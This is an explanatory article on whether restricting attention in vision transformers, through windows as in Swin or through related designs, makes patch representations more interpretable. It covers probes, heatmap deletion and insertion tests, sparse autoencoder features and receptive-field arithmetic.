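# Local attention in vision transformers and whether it makes them more interpretable

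## How an image transformer mixes patches, and the argument for restricting it

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a collection of small square patches. It adapts the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the basic design that most later designs modify. Until then, convolutional networks had dominated image recognition. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so in the early layers what it computes at a given point depends only on nearby pixels. In a vision transformer, information from any patch can reach any other from the first layer on. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) calls this exchange one of the main obstacles to interpreting the models. The question is whether restricting it makes them easier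 to interpret, and what is lost by doing so.

### From pixels to tokens

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches of 16 by 16, gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, with three colour values per pixel. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, the patch's embedding. It then adds a learned vector, the position embedding, which marks where the patch sits in the grid. Without it, the network would treat the image as an unordered collection of patches. The sum is the patch token, the vector that the network carries through all its layers.

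Many vision transformers add an extra token, [CLS], which has no position in the image. It starts out the same for every image and collects information from the patch tokens as it passes through the network. After the last layer, a small classifier predicts the class ("elephant", "shopping cart") from it. The alternative is global average pooling, in which the network averages all the final patch tokens and classifies the average. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the two work about equally well, provided each is trained with its own learning rate.

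### What one layer does

Each layer has a self-attention step and then a step that works on every token separately. For self-attention, the network multiplies each token by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key determines how much of token $j$'s value goes into token $i$:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

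$d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The formula on the left, called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs. Each head has its own matrices. The Base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and the Huge model has 16 in each of its 32.

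The output does not replace the old token. The network adds it to the old token, an arrangement known as a residual or skip connection. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of two layers, then processes each token, and the network again adds the result to what was there:

$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)),\qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard range. Murphy (2026) points out in *From independent patches to coordinated attention* that only the attention step moves information between patches. The MLP processes each token separately.

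### Four patches and two layers

Suppose an image has four patches, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 below them. Each token is a single number, the brightness of its patch: 8, 4, 16 and 0. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the value matrix leaves these numbers unchanged, and we omit the normalisation and the MLP.

Suppose token 1's scores against the four keys are 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 4, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 8, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The attention output is 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.125 × 16 + 0.125 × 0 = 7. The residual connection adds token 1's old value of 8, so its new value is 15. Of this 15, 12 came from patch 1, 1 from patch 2 and 2 from patch 3.

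The other tokens in this example follow the same pattern, with half the weight on themselves, a quarter on the neighbour in the same row and an eighth on each of the remaining two. After one layer, the four tokens are 15, 10, 25.5 and 5.5. When the second layer applies the same weights, token 1 again takes a quarter of token 2, but token 2's value of 10 is already a mixture, with 6 from patch 2, 2 from patch 1 and 2 from patch 3. The table tracks each patch's share of the total weight in token 1.

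| Token 1 | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After one layer | 75% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| After two layers | 58.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| After two layers, without residual connections | 34.4% | 28.1% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| After twelve layers | 26.0% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 24.2% |

After twelve layers, the depth of the Base model, each of the four tokens is almost an even average of the whole image.

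In a real network, the attention weights differ between images, layers and heads, the value matrices transform what they pass on, and the MLPs are non-linear. Jeanneret and colleagues show that an attention step is always a sum with one term per incoming token, so in principle one can work out what each token contributed. But each term is local only if the incoming token was local, which stops being true after the first layer. And because MLPs are non-linear, the patches' contributions no longer separate cleanly once an MLP has processed a mixture of them. For instance, if the MLP squared its input, a mixture of patches 1 and 2 would produce a term containing the product of the two, which can't be assigned to either patch alone.

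### The argument for restriction

Tracing a prediction back to places in the image would help show whether a network recognised a tumour by the tissue or by a marker at the edge of the scan. *SAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a medical image classifier, describes two obstacles to this. A last-layer patch token may hold information from several regions, and a prediction read from the [CLS] token is hard to split into local contributions.

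The proposed remedy is windowed attention, in which a token can draw only on tokens in the same small window of the image. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the best-known design of this kind, uses it to save computation, not to make the model more interpretable.

The case for treating it as an aid to interpretation rests on four premises.

1. Global attention makes deep patch tokens lose local content.
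2. Restricting attention prevents this.
3. Tokens that stay local make predictions and internal mechanisms easier to explain.
4. The capability cost is acceptable compared with other ways to the same end.

The argument needs all four, and any one of them could be false while the other three are true.

**Loss of local content (premise 1).** Global attention doesn't force tokens to mix. The weights in the example were an assumption; a trained network may learn weights that leave most of a token's content in place, and the residual connection carries the old token forward whatever attention adds. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that all the attention heads in the highest layers of their models attended across the whole image. Yet even in the final block, tokens from the interior of the image resembled their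 own patch more than any other. This correspondence was much weaker in a model they trained with global average pooling, so the loss of local content may be due to the method of classification.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) also found in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* that tokens stay local through most of the network, but they disagree about the last layer. They took a classifier trained on the [CLS] token and applied it, unchanged, to single patch tokens from that layer. It correctly classified 75.75% of ImageNet validation images on average, compared with 84.20% for the model used normally, which suggests that every token in that layer holds much the same global information.

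The loss of local information may also be confined to a minority of tokens. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) summarises earlier work on outlier tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually long vectors that appear mainly in uninformative background. They predict the class of the whole image well but their own position and pixels poorly. In PVT, however, a model that merges tokens as it gets deeper, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reports that tokens with longer vectors contain more positional information. Restricting attention to windows may well keep tokens local with an acceptable trade-off, but if local content mostly survives global attention, tokens in the plain model are already local.

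**Prevention (premise 2).** A window limits a single attention step, but mixing builds up over many steps. Suppose patches 1 and 2 in the example formed one window and patches 3 and 4 another, in every layer. Token 1 would then never receive anything from the bottom row, however deep the network, though it could still blend completely with token 2. The network also could not relate the two rows before the final pooling. Liu and colleagues regard that isolation as a weakness and shift the window borders between layers, so that information gradually crosses between windows. Shifting windows may therefore only postpone the mixing.

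Restricting attention to windows may fail to keep tokens local for a second reason. The comparison by Raghu and colleagues suggests that average pooling pushes tokens towards global content. If so, windows don't remove that effect, and Swin would still be subject to it because it classifies by average pooling. Even if global attention does real harm and local tokens are well worth having, windows may not be the way to get them.

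**Easier explanation (premise 3).** Even if each token stays perfectly local, the prediction may not separate into contributions from individual patches. In the Hindered Transformer, designed by Jeanneret and colleagues, patch tokens exchange nothing through attention, and only the [CLS] token gathers information from them. An MLP applied to the [CLS] token would still blend the patches' contributions, so they removed that step too. The class score is a sum of patch contributions only when both changes are made.

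In an ordinary model, the prediction may hardly depend on the final patch tokens. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) concludes that in larger models the skip connection of the [CLS] token cuts the global output off from the patch tokens. A map of local tokens would then describe the image accurately but would not help explain the prediction.

A token's link to its place in the image also doesn't determine which class the classifier assigns to it. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) applied each model's own classifier to its patch tokens and compared the correct class's score on the object with its score on the background. In a standard ViT-B/16 (the Base model with 16-pixel patches), the object scored higher in 98.4% of images. When the same architecture was trained with a different optimisation method, sharpness-aware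 minimisation, the object scored higher in only 6.4%, so the correct class, such as "elephant", usually scored higher on the background. The paper also proves that, in a toy transformer with one layer, both patterns can implement the same optimal classification rule. The reach of attention is the same in both models, so it can't explain the difference.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people rated internal features of three vision transformers and generally found those in the early and late layers easier to interpret than those in the middle. If mixing made features obscure, we would expect the late layers to be the hardest to interpret. Some of the hard middle-layer features were relations, such as the gap between two objects, which a purely local token could not represent.

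Murphy's experiment supports the premise. He trained small vision transformers with a penalty on the information that each attention head passes on. Under the heaviest penalty, only one of 36 heads remained active, and it appeared to signal that a patch recurs elsewhere in the image. When he pasted 4, 16 and then 64 copies of a patch into an image, the head's signal shifted further each time. Internal mechanisms are rarely identified this clearly. But Murphy limited how much information attention carries, not how far it carries it, and he notes that a wide gap remains between these sparse models and models that come near full accuracy.

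**Acceptable loss of accuracy (premise 4).** In the same experiment, Murphy's model classified 69.2% of images correctly on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 classes, with attention removed altogether, compared with 78.2% for the unmodified model. Windows remove far less attention, so the nine-point drop is not an estimate of how much they would reduce accuracy. The loss probably also depends on scale. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the built-in locality of convolution helps when training data are scarce and that large datasets make it unnecessary. Hybrid models, which put convolutional layers before the transformer, did slightly better at small computing budgets, but the advantage vanished in larger models. Windows might therefore reduce accuracy in a large experiment even if they don't in a small one.

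This premise requires comparing windows with "other ways to the same end". *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* (2026) adds a bonus to the attention scores that fades with distance, and the network learns how strongly to apply it, so patches can still attend to distant ones. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) doesn't change the range of attention. It traces poor local features to patch tokens that the model has repurposed to store global information, and treats the [CLS] token and the patch tokens differently inside each layer to reduce the conflict between local and global information. If a change of that kind keeps tokens just as local with fewer drawbacks, windows would be the wrong choice even if the first three premises were true.

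## Four meanings of a readable patch representation

The first premise of the argument is about what patch tokens contain, and the third is about how easily people can explain the model. The word "readable" covers both, so readers can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other. This section separates four meanings of the word: content retention, spatial alignment, traceability and mechanistic readability. Each has its own tests, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

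### Content retention

Content retention is how well one can recover a patch's position and pixels from its token. Researchers usually measure it with a frozen probe, a small classifier trained on a model's representations while the model stays unchanged. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* uses the simplest kind, a single linear layer, which can only compute weighted sums of the token's entries.

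One probe predicts the token's position in the grid. A 14 by 14 grid has 196 positions, so a random guess is right about 0.5% of the time. The paper reports how often the probe picks the exact position and how many patches it is off by on average. The average error can make a useless probe look good, since always guessing the centre of this grid is off by an average of only 5.35 patches. In a hierarchical model that ends with a 7 by 7 grid, a random guess is right 2% of the time and always guessing the centre is off by an average of only 2.65 patches, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of a plain vision transformer.

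A second probe reconstructs the patch's colour values. Its score is the error between the reconstructed values and the true ones.

A token's representation can reveal its position but little about its pixels, since the network could preserve the position embedding while overwriting everything else. Something close to this happens in PVT-b2, a hierarchical model. The probe located its outlier tokens with 100% accuracy, compared with 37.84% for the other tokens, but the outliers were worse for reconstructing pixels and for predicting the image's class. The perfect score may mean little, because the paper counted the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as outliers, which is about one per image in a grid of 49. If that token is nearly always in the same place, the probe only has to learn that one position.

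### Spatial alignment

Spatial alignment is how well a token represents which object or surface is at its position. It doesn't require the token to preserve the pixels, so a token for a patch of carpet could lose the exact weave and still be perfectly aligned if it indicated "carpet".

The first test is segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image. *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* takes models trained only to classify whole images, freezes them, and trains a one-layer classifier on their patch tokens. One of its datasets, ADE20K, has 150 categories. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), averaged over all categories. A category's IoU is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct labelling assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If carpet covers 100 pixels and the classifier marks 80 pixels as carpet, 60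 of them correctly, the IoU for carpet is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 50%.

The second test, dense nearest-neighbour retrieval, involves no training. For each token in a new image, it finds the most similar tokens in a set of labelled images and uses their labels. This is more demanding in one respect, because the search compares whole vectors, so the local object has to account for much of what makes two tokens similar. A trained classifier can pick out a weak signal and ignore the rest of the vector. The tests can rank models differently. Among the smallest models in the paper, the Jumbo variant scored higher than the RoPEViT variant on ADE20K segmentation (20.3% to 19.2%) but lower on retrieval (13.3% to 16.0%).

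Similarity between neighbouring tokens is easier to compute, but it is a poor measure on its own. Neighbours on the same object should resemble each other, but they also do so if every token holds the same global summary of the image. *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* therefore also measures how closely patch tokens resemble the [CLS] token.

Predicting an image's class from a token is different from identifying what lies at that token's position. In DINOv2-G, a large model trained without labels, a linear classifier predicted the image's class correctly from a single outlier token 68.33% of the time, compared with 50.04% for an ordinary token. The position probe was correct for only 7.60% of outliers, compared with 45.48% of ordinary tokens. An outlier token in an empty patch of sky might reveal that the image shows a bird without revealing that the patch shows sky. *Locality-Attending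 Vision Transformer* gives a reason to expect the same effect from global average pooling. Every token has equal weight in the class score, so training pushes the sky tokens towards "bird" as well.

### Traceability

Traceability is how well one can divide a prediction into contributions from image regions. A heatmap is a proposed division that scores each pixel or patch by its importance. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives a reason to be wary of judging a heatmap by whether it highlights the object. A network may recognise a car partly by the road. A heatmap that highlights the road would then be correct, but a comparison with a box drawn around the car would count it as an error.

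They proposed two tests that use the model's own output instead. In the deletion test, one removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the highest, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the heatmap has found what the prediction depends on, the probability falls quickly. The score is the area under this curve (AUC):

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{deletion}}=\int_0^1 P(c\mid x_{-f})\,df$$

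Here $c$ is the predicted class and $x_{-f}$ is the image without the top fraction $f$ of its pixels. A lower area is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a higher area is better in that test.

Suppose we divide a picture of an elephant into five equal regions: head, body, legs, grass and sky. Heatmap A ranks them in that order and heatmap B in the reverse order. The table gives invented probabilities for "elephant" as we remove the regions one at a time.

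| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A (head first) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Heatmap B (sky first) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each step covers a fifth of the image. To get the area, we average the probabilities at the start and end of each step, add the five averages and multiply by 0.2. Heatmap A gets 0.2 × (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.28. Heatmap B gets 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.75 + 0.55 + 0.25) = 0.66. A's area is smaller, so A is the better explanation. If we insert regions into the same blank image in A's order, the probabilities are B's row read from right to left, so A's insertion score is 0.66.

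*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes an example from *RISE* in which hiding about 4% of the pixels changed the classification. It also repeats a warning from earlier work that explanations have no ground truth. Deletion and insertion scores are a substitute for ground truth, and they depend on choices unrelated to the model.

One such choice is what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon, so for insertion they add pixels to a blurred image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary one. The paper also finds that insertion tends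 to favour more spread-out heatmaps.

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) found that the fill can change which model's heatmaps score best. They compared four models on maps of defects in semiconductor wafers. When they set the removed pixels to zero, the vision transformer's heatmaps had the best (lowest) deletion score, 0.221, compared with 0.486 for a ResNet, a convolutional network. When they blurred the pixels instead, the ResNet scored best at 0.559 and the transformer scored 0.693. They also removed pixels in random order as a control. For another convolutional network, DenseNet121, random order scored 0.508 and the heatmap 0.544, so the heatmap was no better than chance.

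A bad score may also be due to the heatmap method. On the same vision transformer and wafer maps, switching to RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, improved the deletion score from 0.221 to 0.093. The prediction was therefore more traceable than the first heatmap suggested. Neither test checks whether the prediction is a sum of separate contributions. For example, if an image shows two elephants and either is enough for the class, the prediction barely changes until both are removed, which a ranking of regions can't express.

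Jia and colleagues also report heatmaps that look right but do not track the model's decision well. They trained the models to detect defects in photographs of industrial products, where the exact outline of each defect is known. The transformer's heatmaps overlapped the defects best, with an IoU of 0.244, while the other three models scored between 0.102 and 0.141. Yet the transformer had the worst deletion score of the four, 0.770, and the ResNet had the best, 0.413. The insertion test weakens this contrast, because the ResNet came last and the transformer just ahead of it. The experiment also used only one training run per model, and the transformer was the least accurate classifier. It still shows that measuring a heatmap's overlap with the object is no substitute for testing it against the model's output.

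### Mechanistic readability

Mechanistic readability is how well one can identify and test a model's internal features and the computations that connect them. The unit of study is the feature rather than the whole token. A feature is usually a direction in the token's vector space that becomes active for a particular pattern, such as blue plumage, and one token may contain many features. Sparse autoencoders are often used to find them.

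Researchers first check whether a feature has a clear meaning. They collect the patches that activate it most and ask people to describe or rate what the patches have in common. Alternatively, a model writes the description, and researchers test whether it predicts which new images activate the feature. Either method can be misleading if the images are too narrow a sample. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a feature in CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, that responded to Rio de Janeiro and the Brazilian flag but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They looked for a counterpart in DINOv2 and found a feature that responded to the same Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps, so someone who had tested it only on pictures of Brazil would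 have misnamed it.

A correct name still doesn't show that the model uses the feature, so the second part of the test is an intervention. Stevens and colleagues rewrite a token as a sum of features and keep the remainder that the features fail to capture. They change the strength of one feature, rebuild the token, add the remainder back and compare the model's output before and after. Because the remainder goes back in, everything except the edited feature cancels:

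$$x' = x + (f'_k - f_k)\,d_k$$

Here $x$ is the old token and $x'$ the new one, $f_k$ and $f'_k$ are the old and new strengths of feature $k$, and $d_k$ is its direction. If the blue plumage feature has strength 3 and we set it to 0, we subtract three times its direction from the token and leave the rest unchanged. If the predicted bird species then changes as expected, the feature influences the prediction. To test a connection between two features, we change the earlier one and measure the later one.

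A feature can have a clear meaning and still be active on patches that don't show it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature called "Despair". In their example it is most active on a patch of background floor, but tracing the activation back to the input leads to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. They checked such tracings with an insertion test, measuring the feature's activation instead of a class probability. Patches chosen by tracing restored the activation much better than the patches where the feature was most active.

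Such cases are a minority. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found few displaced ones before layer 9. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. They acknowledge that judging which features are displaced is subjective. Someone who named a feature from its location alone would usually be right, but would have no warning when the location is misleading.

### Fur or carpet

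A token computed only from a patch that shows short brown fibres may have perfect content retention, with every pixel and the exact position preserved. It still may not contain enough information to tell whether the patch belongs to a dog or to the carpet under it.

Perfect locality, where nothing from outside a patch enters its token, limits how much the token can mean, and a better classifier can't remove that limit. Suppose that 60% of the patches that look like a given patch are fur and 40% are carpet. The best possible answer from the patch alone is always "fur", which is right 60% of the time. Doing better requires information from elsewhere in the image, such as an ear three patches to the left.

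The same holds for features that depend on a combination of parts. For example, Han and colleagues found a "roaring face" feature that requires eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

Content retention and spatial alignment can still coexist. Content retention requires that a token's own pixels and position remain recoverable, and a token can keep them while it takes in information from the ear. Spatial alignment conflicts more with traceability, because the token may represent "fur" at its own patch based on evidence from the ear, which is elsewhere. A heatmap that attributes the token's contribution to its own patch would then be wrong about where the evidence came from, even though the token describes that patch correctly. Windowed attention limits how far away such evidence can be, at least within one layer, but the patch stays ambiguous if the ear lies outside the window.

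### What a probe does not show

A successful probe shows that a token contains information in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it. This is clearest in the last layer of a model that classifies from the [CLS] token. As *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* points out, the training objective of such a model does not depend on the final patch tokens. Setting them all to zero after the last layer would not change the prediction. Ghiasi and colleagues read the image's class from single patch tokens in the last layer, but that information could no longer affect the model's answer. Patch tokens in earlier layers can still affect it, because the [CLS] token can attend to them.

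With global average pooling, every final token contributes to the prediction, but the classifier can ignore some of the information in each token. Suppose a token consists of two numbers, the first encoding its position and the second how elephant-like it is, and the classifier multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 1. A probe can recover the position perfectly, but changing the first number doesn't affect the prediction.

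Probes can also succeed by using indirect evidence. If a token encodes only that the picture shows a beach and that the patch is near the bottom, a segmentation probe will learn to predict "sand" and will often be right. The representation would then appear spatially aligned, although the token contains nothing about the sand itself. Testing the probe on unusual images, with a towel where the sand would normally be, would reveal this.

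A linear probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a more complicated form that the model's later layers can use. A more powerful probe might find it, but the more the probe itself can compute, the less its success reveals about how the model has organised the information. To find out whether the model depends on it, one has to change it inside the model and see whether the output changes.

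## How windows, hierarchies and convolutions limit attention, and how far information still spreads

Premise 2 is that restricting attention keeps deep tokens local. We can check part of it without running a model, because the layout of the windows determines which pixels can reach which token. The rest depends on how strongly a trained network uses the paths the layout allows.

### One image through Swin

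Swin-T, the smallest version that Liu and colleagues describe, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which gives a grid of 56 by 56 tokens. Each patch holds 48 numbers, and a linear layer turns them into a vector of length 96.

The first block (one attention step followed by one MLP) divides the grid into 64 windows of 7 by 7 tokens. A token attends only to the 49 tokens in its own window. If we number the tokens in a row of the grid from 1 to 56, the windows cover tokens 1–7, 8–14, 15–21 and so on.

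The second block moves the window borders by three tokens, across and down. The windows in a row now cover tokens 4–10, 11–17 and so on, with narrow strips left over at the edges (1–3 and 53–56). Tokens 7 and 8, which the first block kept apart, are now in the same window. To save time, the software packs the leftover strips from opposite edges into one window, but a mask stops tokens in one strip from attending to tokens in the other.

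These two blocks make up stage 1. Before stage 2, the network merges each 2 by 2 group of tokens by joining their vectors into one vector of 384 numbers, which a linear layer reduces to 192. This leaves a 28 by 28 grid. Stage 2 again has a regular and a shifted block. Another merge gives a 14 by 14 grid for stage 3, which has six blocks, and a last merge gives a 7 by 7 grid for stage 4, which has two. The windows are 7 by 7 tokens in every stage. After stage 4, global average pooling turns the 49 remaining tokens into one vector for the classifier.

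Merging tokens limits how much image content each one can retain, even without attention. Each final token represents a 32-by-32-pixel square, which has 3,072 colour values, but its vector has only 768 entries. A linear probe therefore can't recover arbitrary pixels from the token, even if the token contains information only from its own square.

Swin also handles position differently from the plain vision transformer. It adds no position embedding to the tokens. Instead, it adds a learned number, the relative position bias, to each attention score:

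$$A=\text{softmax}\left(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d}+B\right)$$

$Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys of the tokens in one window. The entry of $B$ for two tokens depends only on how many rows and columns separate them. In a 7 by 7 window, the row and column offsets each run from −6 to 6, so a head needs 13 × 13 = 169 values. As Purdue University's *Notebook 6* explains, all windows in a layer use the same values. A Swin token therefore never receives a label for its place in the whole image. If a probe can read the position from a deep Swin token, the network must have derived it from indirect cues, such as the edges of the image or what usually appears at the top of a photograph.

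Liu and colleagues removed the query–key term and kept only the bias, so that the attention weights depended on position and not on content. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 81.3% to 79.3%, which suggests that fixed local mixing, much like convolution, can provide most of the network's accuracy.

### How far a token can reach at 224 pixels

A token's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence that token. Windows are square, so we only need to work out the field's width.

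After the first block, each token has information from a window 7 tokens (28 pixels) wide. In the second block, token 10 attends to tokens 4–10. Tokens 4–7 already contain information from the window 1–7, and tokens 8–10 from the window 8–14, so token 10 can draw on tokens 1–14, a span of 56 pixels. The Purdue notebook overstates the reach of such a pair of blocks as up to two window widths in each direction. Two window widths is the total across both directions, and a token in the edge strip 1–3 still has information only from its original window.

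In stage 2, a window spans 56 pixels, and the tokens at its two ends each add 28 pixels from outside it, so the reach is now 112 pixels. The shifted block joins two neighbouring windows and extends the reach to 168 pixels. In stage 3, each row has two windows, each half the image wide. After the first block of that stage, every token reaches 196 of the 224 pixels across the image.

| Stage | Grid | Tokens in one full window | Window width | Widest reach after a regular block | Widest reach after a shifted block |
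|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 1.6% | 28 px | 28 px | 56 px |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 6.3% | 56 px | 112 px | 168 px |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 25% | 112 px | 196 px | 224 px |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 100% | 224 px | 224 px | no shift needed |

The second block of stage 3, which uses shifted windows, gives the middle 49 tokens of the 14 by 14 grid access to the whole image. The third block gives all 196 tokens that access, because it uses regular windows and each of them contains some of those middle tokens. A regular, a shifted and another regular block would connect any two tokens on this grid even if each token entered stage 3 with information only from its own square.

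From the seventh of Swin-T's 12 blocks onwards, any token can contain information from anywhere in the image. This is also true from the seventh block of the larger versions, which have 18 blocks in stage 3 and 24 in total.

In stage 4, a single window covers the whole grid, so attention is global. Liu and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from the sizes they list. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.swin_transformer* sets the shift to zero when the window is at least as large as the grid, so both blocks of stage 4 are global. At this resolution, the last two layers of a Swin-T therefore have the same reach as ordinary vision transformer layers on 49 large patches.

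The shift causes most of the early spread. Liu and colleagues also trained a Swin-T in which every block uses the regular windows. By the same calculation, a token in that model reaches 28 pixels in stage 1, 56 in stage 2 and 112 in stage 3. The four quarters of the image stay separate for ten of the 12 blocks, until the last merge. The model classified 80.2% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 81.3% for the version with shifts. The version without shifts is more interesting for interpretation, because it guarantees that even fairly deep in the network, a token contains no information from the other quarters.

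### Larger images

The guarantee holds for more blocks if the image grows but the window stays the same size. At 448 pixels, the four grids are 112, 56, 28 and 14 tokens wide. A window in stage 4 then covers a quarter of the tokens, as it does in stage 3 at 224 pixels, and the last block shifts its windows. Corner tokens first reach the whole image in the first block of stage 4, which is the eleventh of 12 blocks.

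Detection and segmentation often use images larger than this. Liu and colleagues got their best object detection results using images of up to 1,400 pixels on the shorter side and an added layer of global attention after the last stage. They don't report how much that layer contributed, but it means that not every model with "Swin" in its name uses windowed attention throughout.

The window can also be enlarged with the image, and Liu and colleagues describe how to stretch the position biases to a new window size. With windows 12 tokens wide and an image 384 pixels wide, the grids are 96, 48, 24 and 12 tokens wide. Each stage has the same number of windows as before, and the restriction ends at the same point. A claim that Swin is local should therefore include both the image size and the window size.

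### Other ways to restrict attention

Neighbourhood attention, which Hassani and colleagues proposed in 2023, centres a window on each token instead of dividing the grid into fixed windows. Each token attends to its nearest neighbours, for example a 7 by 7 block. No window border separates adjacent tokens, so the windows don't need to shift between layers. Away from the edges, each layer extends the receptive field by three tokens on each side, so it is 13 tokens across after two layers, compared with at most 14 in Swin. On a 14 by 14 grid, a corner token needs four layers to reach the opposite corner, compared with three in Swin. The receptive fields are more regular than Swin's and cover the image almost as quickly.

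PVT, the hierarchical model whose outlier tokens turned out to contain a lot of positional information, doesn't use windows. *Vision Transformer* (Fu, 2022) describes how it saves computation by shrinking the grid of keys and values before attention, while keeping a query for every token. If the network shrinks a 56 by 56 grid by a factor of eight in each direction, each query attends to only 49 keys, and each key summarises an 8 by 8 group of tokens. A token can therefore draw on the entire image from the first layer, though only coarsely. For premise 2, this means that results from PVT can show how merging tokens affects a representation, but not how windows affect it.

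MaxViT, by Tu and colleagues (2022), alternates between block attention and grid attention. Block attention works within 7 by 7 windows, like a regular Swin block. Grid attention then connects 49 tokens spaced evenly over the whole image. On a 56 by 56 grid, these are every eighth token in each direction. Each has already collected information from its own window, and together they come from 49 of the 64 windows. After the first pair of attention steps, a MaxViT token can therefore draw on about three quarters of the image, even without counting the model's convolutions. Although each step involves few tokens, the model as a whole is hardly local. *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* classes it among designs that mix local and global attention.

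Hybrid models get their locality from convolution. In the usual layout of CoAtNet, by Dai and colleagues (2021), the first two stages after the initial layers use convolutions and the last two use global attention. With a 224-pixel input, attention begins on a 14 by 14 grid. Like Swin, CoAtNet processes locally first and globally later, but the change is abrupt because the first attention layer already connects all tokens.

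ConViT, by d'Ascoli and colleagues (2021), leaves the choice to training. Each attention head computes two sets of weights, one from the content of the tokens ($C$) and one from their relative positions ($P$), and a learned gate $g$ between 0 and 1 blends them:

$$A_{ij}=(1-g)\,C_{ij}+g\,P_{ij}$$

At the start of training, the positional weights make the heads behave roughly like a convolution, with each head attending to a different nearby offset. Unlike Swin, the network can abandon this locality if it is unhelpful, because each head can lower its gate and attend based on content.

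### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

So far we have counted a pixel as part of the receptive field if it can influence the token at all. This is the theoretical receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, defined the effective receptive field as the region whose pixels have a non-negligible influence. They measured influence by the derivative

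$$\frac{\partial y_{0,0}}{\partial x_{i,j}}$$

which is how much the output $y$ at the centre changes when the pixel at position $(i,j)$ changes very slightly. Because the answer depends on the image, they averaged over many inputs.

The effective field is usually much smaller, because a pixel near the centre can reach the output by many routes and a pixel at the edge by only a few. Suppose there are four layers, and each value in a layer is the sum of two neighbouring values in the layer below. The output then depends on five inputs, which reach it by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 routes, so the middle input accounts for 6 of the 16 routes.

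With more layers, this pattern approaches a Gaussian bell curve. For $n$ layers that each average $k$ neighbouring values, Luo and colleagues derive its standard deviation:

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Twelve layers with $k=7$ have a theoretical field 73 positions wide, but the standard deviation of the influence is only 6.9, so about 95% of it comes from the middle 28 positions. With four times as many layers, the theoretical field becomes about four times as wide but the effective field only twice as wide. They also found that skip connections shrink the effective field, while reducing the resolution between layers enlarges it. Swin uses both skip connections and resolution reduction. The proof covers convolutional networks and doesn't carry over to attention, whose weights change with the image and need not favour nearby tokens.

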